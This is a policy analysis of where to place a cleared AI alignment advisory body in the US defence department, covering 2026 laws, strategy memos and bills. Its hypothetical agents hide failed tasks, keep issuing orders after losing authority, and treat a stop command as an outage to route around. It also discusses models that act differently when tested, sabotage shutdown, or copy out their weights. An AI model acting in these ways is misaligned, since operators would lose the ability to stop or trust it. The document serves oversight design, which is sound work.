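| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary establishes the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names organisations to take the lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the assessment method |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary chooses a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

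The Secretary must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. The team lasts three years longer than the AI Futures Steering Committee, so its work could continue after the current administration ends.

The compulsory assessments cover only "major" systems. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users a year, and it must form part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but a targeting agent with 40 trained operators would fall outside the definition, however much it could do without their approval. Although the number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a fault would inconvenience, it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do on its own.

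The required method covers performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. It doesn't mention alignment, human override or models that behave differently in tests, but the team may add anything it considers appropriate. The team may also reuse assessments by other government agencies, so the department doesn't have to build every test itself.

The larger weakness is that the head of the AI office will direct the writing of the standards by which the Secretary judges GenAI.mil, the office's own product. The law also charges the team with enabling "rapid development or procurement" of models. The operational test director, who has no such product to defend, is not a required member, though the Secretary could add that office. The standards will not necessarily be weak, since the AI office knows the systems better than anyone else and the other members may well object to a lenient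 draft. But Congress has made one official responsible for both building a system and directing the writing of the standards for judging it. DARPA avoids this arrangement by barring its testers from building the agents they test.

### The Harrigan amendment

On 16 June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", led by the head of the AI office, to prepare the department for AGI (Harrigan 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyber attack, persuasion and self-improvement.

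Several of the proposed duties would suit an alignment body:

- read AI developers' risk frameworks, along with classified documents on advanced AI
- define levels of AGI for the department's use, with attention to "model autonomy" and "strategic deception"
- run war games on how advanced AI could cause a sudden crisis, and write plans for responding with the developers and the owners of large computing clusters
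- look for gaps in the department's legal powers and staff that would hamper a response
- teach generals, admirals and senior civilians about alignment and control

The amendment also did more than most proposals to secure expert staff. The office would have to set minimum staff qualifications, including knowledge of alignment research, and at least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working at leading AI laboratories and companies. Every year the office would report to Congress how many posts it had filled and how many people had left. With such a report on the Responsible AI Division, Congress might have learned about the seven empty posts without waiting for an audit.

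Most of the initiative nevertheless concerned developments outside the department. Its three stated purposes were to study what AGI means for national security, to analyse competition with China and other adversaries, and to develop defences against their AI. A new analytical unit would track Chinese progress. The department's own systems came up mainly in the training for senior leaders, so the office could have met most of the requirements without testing whether GenAI.mil's models do what their users intend.

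The amendment would also have worsened the office's conflict of interest. The office would have had to assess the value of a secret, centralised project to build AGI, led by the department. The same staff would struggle to advise on whether to build such a system and also warn impartially about its dangers. Harrigan included one check, an initial report to Congress on the office's past performance that had to identify "specific deficiencies". But the Secretary would have written that report, and the office would then have chosen the benchmarks for its own progress.

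The House adopted amendment 153, a Harrigan proposal on the office, by voice vote. It was part of a package of 54 amendments that also covered dental anaesthesia and LED lighting for ships, and the rules allowed 40 minutes of debate for the whole package. The vote shows little more than that nobody objected strongly.

The adopted version may also have been narrower. The summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's list describes an amendment that would "prioritize tracking PRC AI capabilities" (PRC meaning the People's Republic of China) and require a strategy against adversaries' AI. It doesn't mention AGI, alignment or the staffing rules, but it is only one sentence long, so those parts may have survived. Adoption by the House did not make the amendment law, since negotiators from the two chambers could still rewrite or remove it.

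### Working beside the office

An advisory body could get many of the benefits of this placement without reporting to the head of the AI office. It would need a current copy of the list of AI uses, access to GenAI.mil's records, and notice before the office starts a project that gives an agent new powers. The body would have to handle the records carefully, because more than a million people have used the platform and some of what they typed is sensitive. It could start with samples from which the office had removed names.

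One or two of the body's staff could also work in the AI office while someone outside the office paid them and decided on their promotion. They would hear about a 90-day project in its first week. The office would have a reason to accept them if they brought skills that its own division lacks, and it probably lacks several because seven posts are empty.

Section 1533 lets the Secretary add any part of the department to the assessment team, so he could give a seat to an alignment body if he had set it up within the department rather than as an outside contractor. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method. If the body joined early that year, it would have a few months to propose a test for models that behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, and a rule to include powerful agents in the assessments even when they have fewer than 500 users.

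## Whether a department that puts rapid adoption first would heed the warnings

An advisory body's warning works only if an official receives it, accepts that it is true, and changes a decision because of it. Suppose the body finds that an AI agent on the department's Secret network hides the tasks it has failed to finish. An aide might file the report without reading it. The official in charge might read it and conclude that the test was artificial. Or the official might accept the finding and leave the agent running, because a unit depends on it and the next version is due in a month. That could be the right choice if the unit would be worse off without the agent.

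The body's place in the department mostly affects whether its warnings reach the right person. That person's response depends more on instructions from the department's leaders, which since January 2026 have focused on adopting AI quickly.

### What the January 2026 strategy orders

On the day he made Michael the department's sole chief technology officer, Hegseth also signed an AI strategy, a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026). In it he described military AI as a race and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Much of the work goes through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, Swarm Forge and Agent Network. Each has a single accountable leader. The main deadlines are short:

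| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Every service, command and agency picks at least three projects of its own to follow the seven |
| 9 April 2026 | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 8 July 2026 | The acquisition undersecretary puts "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services |
| 9 July 2026 | The seven projects give their first demonstrations to users |
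| 30 days after a model's public release | The AI office can have the model deployed |

The 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time for testing. If the body needed three months to study a model, it would report two months after people had started to use it. A separate presidential order of June 2026 might help, because it lets developers give the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. If the department shared that access with its advisers, they could have about 60 days with a model before the deployment deadline. But the order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer could decline to give early access.

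#### How the department measures success

Hegseth told the AI office to measure how fast the seven projects deploy and improve their systems, and to report the results every month to the Deputy Secretary and Michael. The office also ranks a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. For the wider effort, it measures how much people use each system and how much the system helps their missions. Those figures are to be the main basis for deciding which systems get more money and which end.

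These measures are a sensible way to find tools that nobody wants. They would not reveal an agent that hides its mistakes, because its users would think it was working well and keep using it. An official who withdrew the agent would see the figures fall the next month.

#### What Hegseth wrote about risk

Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

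He did not define alignment. The sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant disagreement between offices rather than the behaviour of AI models. Either way, an official could quote it to set aside a warning about a misaligned model. If he did mean the behaviour of models, he at least acknowledged that the risk exists. But his judgement is general and makes no exception for unusually severe faults, so the advisory body would have to persuade someone that its finding deserved one.

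Hegseth also listed "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including testing and certification, along with obstacles to hiring, contracting and data sharing. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. If Hegseth's successor signed a memo requiring the body's review before the department fields an agent, the board could probably waive that review, but it couldn't do so if Congress had written the requirement into law.

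#### The new meaning of "Responsible AI"

Hegseth kept the term "Responsible AI" but used it for two different instructions. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models whose developers don't restrict lawful military applications. Neither is about testing, monitoring or human control.

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers that the strategy targets, but the memo's own list of blockers includes neither. The memo doesn't cancel the older guidance, but the AI office has to bring all of it into line with the memo and could use this instruction to weaken much of it.

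Parts of the strategy would help an alignment body. The AI office can order the release of any of the department's data to cleared people with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. If the office made requests on the body's behalf, the body might get a service's test logs in weeks. Programme managers must also buy systems whose components they can replace quickly, which would make it easier to remove a faulty model without losing the whole system. The body could also use the benchmarks for truthful answers, since a model that conceals its errors is not giving truthful answers, whatever its political slant.

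### Commercial models on classified networks

In 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the companies agreed to provide their AI "for lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Hegseth had ordered.

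These terms settle who decides what the military may do with a model, but leave open whether the model will do what the military asks. A contract could allow every lawful use and still require the developer to hand over its test results and report any strange behaviour by the model.

The move to classified networks also changes who can notice a problem. Anthropic could search its own transcripts for incidents, but a developer may be unable to do the same on a Top Secret network, where the government owns the records and few of the developer's engineers can read them. Unless the agreements give developers access, the department will have to search the records itself. That strengthens the case for an advisory body with access to the records, but it also means that fewer outsiders could confirm a finding that an official doubted.

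### What the White House has added

The September 2026 executive order on "super intelligence" adds almost nothing about safety. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order makes agencies use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The article mentions no safety requirement, and no task for the department beyond the new wording required of every agency.

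The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing legal definition of AI. Several laws and bills rely on that definition, so a new one could widen or narrow what they cover.

On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a separate accord that does deal with safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

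The accord might still be useful to the body, because companies that audit their controls will have audit reports that the body could ask to see. But only four of the eight suppliers to the classified networks signed it: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection did not sign.

In keeping with Hegseth's strategy, Trump directed the military and the national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The White House's June order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also directs the Secretary to prioritise the cyber defence of the department's information systems within 30 days. Better cyber defence would make it harder for a misbehaving agent to break into other computers, but it would do less to stop an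 agent that already has permission to use them.

### The case that officials would ignore the warnings

Michael is the official most likely to receive a warning. When the strategy came out, he said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that he has also argued that the department has used too little AI in the past. Someone who thinks the main mistake of the last decade was moving too slowly will need strong evidence before he agrees to slow down.

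Evidence about loss of control is rarely as strong as an official with a deadline would want. An engineer who reports that a drone's battery catches fire can show the burnt drone. An alignment researcher usually has a set of transcripts, a judgement about what the model was doing in them, and an estimate of how often it might happen elsewhere. Other experts will read the same transcripts differently, so the official can choose the more comfortable reading without being dishonest.

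Cuts at the operational test office and the empty Responsible AI posts that GAO found also leave the department with fewer people to notice when a warning goes unanswered. These shortages make it more likely that a good report would be overlooked, though they don't prove that officials would ignore one.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

People who expect the department to ignore warnings often point to its dispute with Anthropic, which held one of the four contracts from 2025. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude in either way and that a supplier should not set limits on military operations.

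In late February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials normally reserve this label for suppliers that an adversary might exploit, and it can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the label in court in March, and the department left the company out of the classified-network agreements in May. On 8 October Vincent described the dispute as ongoing and the relationship as "sharply fractured", although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the White House accord nine days earlier.

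The dispute was about permitted uses, and nobody in it claimed that Claude was escaping human control, so it is only indirect evidence of how the department would treat a warning about loss of control. Anthropic was also a supplier refusing to provide something, whereas an advisory body would leave the decision to the department. An official who objects to a company's veto might be willing to hear the same concern from cleared experts who have no power to refuse.

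Part of Anthropic's argument was technical, since it maintained that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without people. Officials didn't have to rebut this, because they could answer that the decision was theirs. They could respond to an advisory body's technical findings the same way, and the department would then have received a warning without deciding whether it was true.

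The severity of the response probably matters more than the subject of the dispute. Other suppliers have seen what happened to a company that said no in public, and they may now be slower to volunteer bad news about their own models. The advisory body would depend on these suppliers for much of its evidence.

### The case that commanders would listen

Military officers have a professional interest in weapons they can control. A commander whose drone attacks the wrong vehicle may kill friendly soldiers or civilians, and will have to answer for it. The armed services also have longer experience with dangerous machines than companies that sell chatbots, and they routinely ground aircraft when a part looks unsafe. They would probably be at least as concerned about a faulty AI model as about a faulty aircraft part.

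Their existing policy reflects this. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, has several requirements in its January 2023 version that an alignment researcher would recognise:

- Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.
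- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
- Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the department fields them. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need.

The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive doesn't always require a person to approve each attack. But a body that showed an operator couldn't reliably switch a weapon off would be reporting a breach of the department's rules, which is much easier than persuading officials to adopt a new one. Michael, as undersecretary for research and engineering, is among those who review a weapon before development, so he would have a formal reason to read the finding.

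The department's older argument that trust speeds adoption still has some force under the new strategy, because a project leader who wants good usage figures has a reason to fix faults that discourage soldiers from using a tool. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators within days and quick updates in response. A complaint that a model invents map coordinates could move through such a system faster than through the old one.

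### From malfunction to a system that resists correction

These reasons are fairly convincing for a system that breaks, but weaker for a capable system that resists correction. An alignment body would exist largely because a capable system might do that.

If an agent that keeps a supply network running malfunctions and sends fuel to the wrong base, somebody complains and an operator switches it off. But an agent might instead learn in training to treat every interruption as an obstacle to its task. It might be the best agent the unit had ever used until an operator sent the command to stop. It might then handle the command like any other outage and move its work to another server. It wouldn't need any wish to survive or hostility towards people to do this.

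The commander's interest in obedience helps only if the commander can see disobedience. This agent would give no sign of a problem in ordinary work, and a short trial might not reveal one either. The Claude Mythos 5.2 audits showed that a model can recognise a test and behave differently as a result. The commander would then have to weigh months of good results against a worrying report from people outside the unit.

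Directive 3000.09 would help only in part. It applies to weapons and excludes cyber tools and unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the supply agent, the chatbots or most of the agents on GenAI.mil. Even where it applies, a procedure for switching functions off protects people only if the system can't interfere with the switch. That is a safe assumption for a missile with a simple guidance computer, but less so for an agent that can write software and has an account on the network that carries the command.

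The directive is also department policy, not a statute, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. Its authority appears broad enough to cover the directive, though waiving a rule on human control of weapons would be a much bigger step than waiving a paperwork requirement.

Trust is the weakest of the three reasons here, because users would already trust the supply agent. A project leader who fixes faults that users notice in order to keep usage high has no similar reason to look for hidden ones.

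Demonstrations and less disruptive remedies could narrow the gap. Officers are familiar with disobedience, so one who watches an agent carry on after an order to stop may take the problem more seriously than one who reads a score for evaluation awareness. The body should therefore try to turn its suspicions into trials that a commander can watch, even though some of them won't reproduce on demand. The strategy makes delay risky for the official who orders it, but the body could often recommend something smaller, such as removing the agent's permission to start new processes, requiring a person's approval for one class of command, or going back to last month's model. An official who half believes a warning might agree to any of these.

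Neither would be enough if the only safe advice were to wait or to withdraw the system. That advice might matter most, but on present evidence it is the advice the department would be least likely to follow.

### Congress as a second audience

If the department's leaders did not act on a serious warning, the advisory body would need to take it elsewhere, most obviously to the congressional defence committees. These committees can read classified reports, call officials to testify, withhold money, and write into law requirements that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. However, they are slow and cannot order a commander to switch off an agent.

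#### The bill on military AI

The most relevant bill is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced on 2 June 2026. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, which has not adopted it, so it remains one senator's proposal. The bill would require the Secretary to designate some uses of AI as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the department's systems, and any role in selecting targets for nuclear weapons or launching them.

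The department could not deploy AI for such a use until a senior official had approved it in writing. The official would have to be at least an undersecretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before signing, the official would have to make sure that the department had, as appropriate to the use:

- tested the system realistically, including against an adversary where feasible
- completed a legal and policy review
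- recorded its known limits and the ways it can fail
- given trained operators clear procedures to override or stop it
- prepared a fallback in case it behaves strangely
- set up logs and continuous monitoring after deployment

Much of this would turn the approach of Directive 3000.09 into law and extend it beyond weapons. The written approval would be especially useful to an advisory body. An official can now leave a warning unanswered, and nobody can tell whether the official disbelieved it or never saw it. If the body's finding were in the file, the official would have to sign the approval with that warning on record, and Congress could later ask why the official signed.

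The bill has gaps. Michael is an undersecretary, so he could approve a system his own organisations built. The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances, but only for the first deployment of each category of use. With new models arriving within 30 days of release, the system Congress heard about could be several models out of date by the end of the year. The supply agent might count as "mission-critical logistics", which the bill mentions as a possible high-consequence use, but the Secretary would have to designate it.

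The bill's list of incidents comes closer to describing loss of control than section 1535 does. The list includes deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, and a model trying on its own to copy out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

#### The bill on commercial frontier models

In October 2026 Gillibrand joined Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had written to Hegseth about the steering committee, on a bill covering companies that supply these models and have AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Vincent explained that the Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue regulations on what the companies must report.

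The companies would describe their security, who has access to their models' weights, and any past evasions of safeguards or unprompted autonomous actions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

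These reporting deadlines start only when a company notices something and, for worrying behaviour, decides that it matters. Under a seven-day rule, the department would have learned of Anthropic's January 2026 incident in August at the earliest. Even so, the reports would give an alignment body a steady supply of evidence that it now has to negotiate for, and the legal duty to report would protect a supplier that was nervous about volunteering bad news.

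The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Banks stressed foreign theft and insider threats, while Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was moving towards deployment "without commonsense guardrails". This probably helps the bill, because a senator with no interest in misaligned AI may still vote for a report on who can access the weights, and the same report would include the autonomous actions.

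#### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which officials to question and which bills to consider. The AI Futures Steering Committee's report, due on 31 January, will go to committees under these new chairs, who may look harder at what it leaves out.

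Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January will lapse, so Gillibrand and Banks would have to reintroduce theirs. Gillibrand will then be in the majority, but President Trump can still veto a bill. His administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance said at the launch of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Reporting duties for defence contractors have a better chance than general regulation, because Congress could put them in a defence policy law that the president is reluctant to block.

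An opposition majority would pay more attention to the body's warnings but would also put the body at more risk. If a chair used a classified warning mainly to embarrass Hegseth, Hegseth might treat the advisers as opponents and stop giving them access. The body could reduce this risk by sending its findings to the Deputy Secretary and the senior members of both parties at the same time, on a schedule fixed in law, so that no single report looked like a leak or an appeal to one side. The final text of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA is already written, so the next regular chance to create that schedule is the fiscal year 2028 NDAA, which Congress would normally pass in December 2027.

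## One warning followed through the four placements

Suppose a military command uses an AI agent to plan deliveries of fuel and spare parts. The AI office supplies the agent, which runs on a commercial model and sends orders directly to depots and truck crews. The advisory body tests the agent 200 times. Partway through each run, an operator withdraws the agent's authority, after which it should stop issuing orders. It stops in 197 runs and continues in three.

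### What three failures in 200 runs mean

The agent failed in 1.5% of 200 test runs, but that is too few runs to estimate the true rate precisely. The usual textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a 95% interval from −0.2% to 3.2%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson's method for pass/fail results, after comparing methods on simulated and real data.

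If a fraction p of n runs fail, Wilson's 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 0.015 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. At 10,000 runs a month, the agent would carry on about 150 times (plausibly anywhere from 50 to 430) after losing its authority.

Those monthly figures apply only if an operator withdraws authority in every run, as in the tests. If operators withdraw it in only one of every 50 real runs, there would be 200 withdrawals a month and about three failures, plausibly one to nine. The body would need to find out how often operators withdraw authority before quoting a monthly figure. It should also check whether the agent could detect that it was being tested. If it could, the interval might be a poor guide to real use.

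### Why the numbers support both "pause" and "proceed"

Two officials could read the figures correctly and still disagree about whether to pause the agent. One could argue for a pause because people must be able to stop the agent every time, nobody knows why it carried on, and the true failure rate could be nearly three times the measured one. The other could argue for keeping it running because it stopped 98.5% of the time, human planners sometimes miss a cancelled order too, and a pause would send the command back to a slower method that also produces errors.

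They disagree about how much harm a stray order does, which the test did not measure. Say the agent saves the command 3,000 hours of staff work a month. With 150 failures a month, it saves time overall if staff can fix each one in under 20 hours. Across the interval, that break-even point runs from about 7 hours to 60. If a clerk can cancel a stray order in ten minutes, the official who wants to proceed is right at every failure rate in the interval. But staff hours are the wrong measure if a stray order could send fuel trucks down a mined road.

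A limit set beforehand would help. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, advised the department to define acceptable failure rates before it tests a model for deception or resistance to oversight. The rate would depend on the use and could be 0% for some, such as warfighting. With a limit of 0.1%, the 200 runs would mean "pause", because the whole interval lies above it. With a limit of 5%, they would mean "proceed". With a limit of 2%, the body would have to run more tests. Even 30 failures in 2,000 runs would leave an interval of about 1.1% to 2.1%, which still includes the limit.

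Pistillo and Stix warn against treating any such limit as precise, since researchers cannot yet say exactly how much of this behaviour is safe. They would also treat a failure that testers had to provoke as less worrying than one that appeared unprompted. But even a rough limit stops an official from choosing the standard after seeing the result. The department probably has no such limit for this agent. According to FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, it lacks standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety.

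In June 2026, Representative Foushee of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the House defence bill that would bar the department from spending money on an advanced AI system that the Secretary had found to pose "unacceptable risk to human control", including any that had shown it could resist shutdown. The Secretary would first have to set criteria and a standard of evidence, and the developer could respond before a final decision. Three failures might be enough to bar a system under such a rule. But Pistillo and Stix note that models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown in controlled simulations, so a strict reading could bar many of the models that the department now uses.

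### The warning under each host

#### The Deputy Secretary

An aide would probably read the finding first and decide whether it deserved the Deputy Secretary's time. The most likely cause of delay is a request for comments. The AI office could take three weeks to reply that the test was unrealistic, and the aide might not know enough to judge whether that was true. The Deputy Secretary could also limit the report to a few readers.

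If he accepted the finding, he could order this command and any other to stop using the agent. Only the Secretary or the president could overrule him. He could also reject the warning without telling anyone. But Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA that requires written notice to the congressional defence committees, with reasons, within 30 days of a waiver of the department's policy on autonomous weapons. A delivery planner is probably not a weapon under that policy, but Congress could require the same notice whenever an official rejects a serious warning from the body.

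#### The research and engineering undersecretary

If the body were a panel of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, the full board would hear the finding before Michael did. Waiting seven weeks for the next meeting would mean about 240 more failures at the central estimate, and waiting three months would mean about 450. A group on a contract like JASON's could report the finding within days to the agency that ordered the study.

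Michael could then tell the AI office to pause the agent, without asking anyone's permission. He could also let the agent keep running and not pass the report on. The Deputy Secretary could overrule him, but would have to know about the decision first. If the Army had bought the agent itself, Michael would have less control over it and would probably have to persuade the Army to pause it.

#### DARPA

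A DARPA programme manager would learn of the finding first and would probably be the most interested. The manager could pay a university team to build a simulated supply network, run the agent 20,000 times and find out what the three failures had in common. The finding might go unreported for months while the team worked, because researchers prefer to understand a result before they announce it.

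The only decision DARPA controls is what to research next. DARPA's director would have to write to the AI office or to Michael to get the agent paused, and either could decline.

#### The AI office

This host could fix the agent faster than any other. The engineers who maintain the agent could hear about the failures the same afternoon, and within days they could cut its connection to the depots, require a person to approve each order, or go back to an earlier version.

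The office's head could delay a wider warning by asking for a second round of tests. The request would sound reasonable, but the results could mislead everyone. Another 200 runs would produce no failures about 5% of the time if the true failure rate were still 1.5%, and about 37% of the time if it were 0.5%. The office would need roughly 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

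The finding might also stay on the office's own bug list. The engineers would fix this agent, but an Air Force unit with a similar agent on the same model would never hear about the problem. Michael could overrule the office's head, but a repair that looked routine would give him no reason to get involved.

#### A reporting route that Congress may add

In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee drafted a programme that would give warnings from any of the four hosts a second route. The Secretary would name one official to receive reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities from across the department, including those found in testing. Incidents would include a system operating outside its approved limits or behaving in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm, so the three failures would probably qualify. The official could coordinate repairs, new tests or limits on use, and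 the department could not punish service members, employees or contractors merely for reporting in good faith.

The Secretary would choose the official, who could be the head of the AI office. Negotiators on the final bill may also have changed or dropped the programme.

### A warning about a whole type of model

Suppose the body tests agents built on models from four companies, and each agent carries on in three runs out of 200. If the four share an underlying rate, 12 failures in 800 runs suggest that it is between about 0.9% and 2.6%. The body suspects that the cause is a training method all four companies use, which rewards a model for finishing its task.

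Agents of this type might draft contracts, sort intelligence reports and write code for dozens of units, so there is no single programme to pause. Switching them all off would disrupt far more work than stopping one delivery planner. The useful decision is a rule, such as requiring every agent to have a cut-off on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

The Deputy Secretary's advantage is larger in this version because he could impose the rule on every service at once. The AI Futures Steering Committee, if it is meeting, also already brings him together with the services' second-in-command officers. But every service would have a reason to object, so he would have to give the warning more attention and support.

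Michael could write the rule into the technical standards he sets for the department. But his conflict of interest would be worse than before, because a new requirement for all agents could delay many projects he has promised to speed up, whereas pausing one agent delays only one.

DARPA would do better than it did with the single agent, because it could research why a training method produces this behaviour. The answer could help all four companies, but DARPA still could not impose the rule.

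The AI office would lose most of its advantage, because it could repair its own agents quickly but could not order the Navy to do the same. Its best option would be to add a test for this fault to the assessment method that its head's team is writing. That method isn't due until June 2027, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year.

The companies might notice the problem before the department does. Under the reporting bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, as Vincent described it, each AI contractor would report only its own failures, which might look like minor bugs. Someone who read all four reports could see the pattern, so the advisory body should get copies wherever it sits.

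The subcommittee's draft is also stronger here. If the official classed the fault as needing a department-wide response, the department would have to write a plan to correct it and check that the fixes were in place before it continued to use the affected systems. This requirement would give the official a strong reason to class the fault as a matter for individual programmes instead.

### The five questions compared

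| | Deputy Secretary | Research and engineering undersecretary | DARPA | AI office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | The Deputy Secretary, and the members if their charter allows it | Senior officials and Congress for a board panel, or agencies that order studies under a contract | DARPA, often from members' proposals | The office's head |
| Who grants access? | The Deputy Secretary, across the department | The undersecretary for his own organisations, and the services for theirs | Whoever owns the data | The office for its own platforms, and the services for theirs |
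| Who pays? | The Secretary's budget | The undersecretary, or several agencies under a contract | DARPA, for a few years at a time | The office |
| Who reads the findings first? | Probably an aide | The full board, or the agency that ordered the study | A programme manager | The agent's engineers or the office's head |
| Who can close the body? | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The undersecretary | DARPA's director | The office's head |

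A law could take away the power to close the body in any of the four columns. Several other entries are open to argument:

- **Access under the Deputy Secretary:** An order from him should open any file, but the operational test office had trouble reaching its test data despite its direct line to the Secretary.
- **Questions at DARPA:** Members may have more freedom than the table suggests, if DARPA usually accepts the topics they propose, as it may do with its ISAT study group.
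- **Payment under the undersecretary:** Several paying agencies protect a group only if they can still place orders when the main sponsor leaves, as JASON's other customers learned in 2019.
- **First reader in the AI office:** Engineers are the best first readers for a fault in one agent and probably the worst for a fault in every agent, because they can solve their own part of the problem and move on.
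- **Closure in the AI office:** Nobody has to close a body that has no staff, and most of the office's Responsible AI posts were empty in early 2026.

Placement under the Deputy Secretary is strongest on access and on the decisions a finding could change. The AI office is faster when the warning concerns a single agent, and a contract gives members more freedom to choose their questions.

### What others have proposed

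No published proposal appears to name and justify a host for an independent, cleared body that would advise the department on alignment, though several come close.

Two proposals name the AI office. Harrigan's amendment would have given the work to the office's own staff rather than to independent advisers, and it gave no reasons for choosing that office. The office's head would have sent policy recommendations to the Secretary, the president and Congress, a useful power that an advisory body could copy. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from a group that supports veterans in Congress, includes a one-line request to add threats from artificial general intelligence to the office's duties, with no argument for the placement.

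*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers how to make a single national AGI project safer, suggests a separate body to follow adversaries' progress and plan for crises. This body could be an office in the Defense Department, similar to the Office of Net Assessment or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It would stay strictly apart from the teams building AI to avoid conflicts of interest. An alignment advisory body would have a different job, but the same reason for separation applies to it at least as well, and counts against placing it in the AI office.

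Two other proposals look outside the department's own offices:

- A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess frontier models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal staff would still make the final decision.
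- NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), from a federal committee that advised on AI, wanted the Department of Commerce to lead the sponsorship of a new AI safety body, with support from interested agencies such as the Defense or Energy departments. It cited the AI and security expertise that Commerce and the Energy Department's laboratories already had.

Pressure can come from government as well as from developers' money. The research centres depend on government sponsors, who may want a model approved quickly. A body under Commerce would be free of the Defense Department's deadlines but would have to ask for nearly every classified file.

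### Mixed designs

#### A body under the Deputy Secretary that uses the AI office's data

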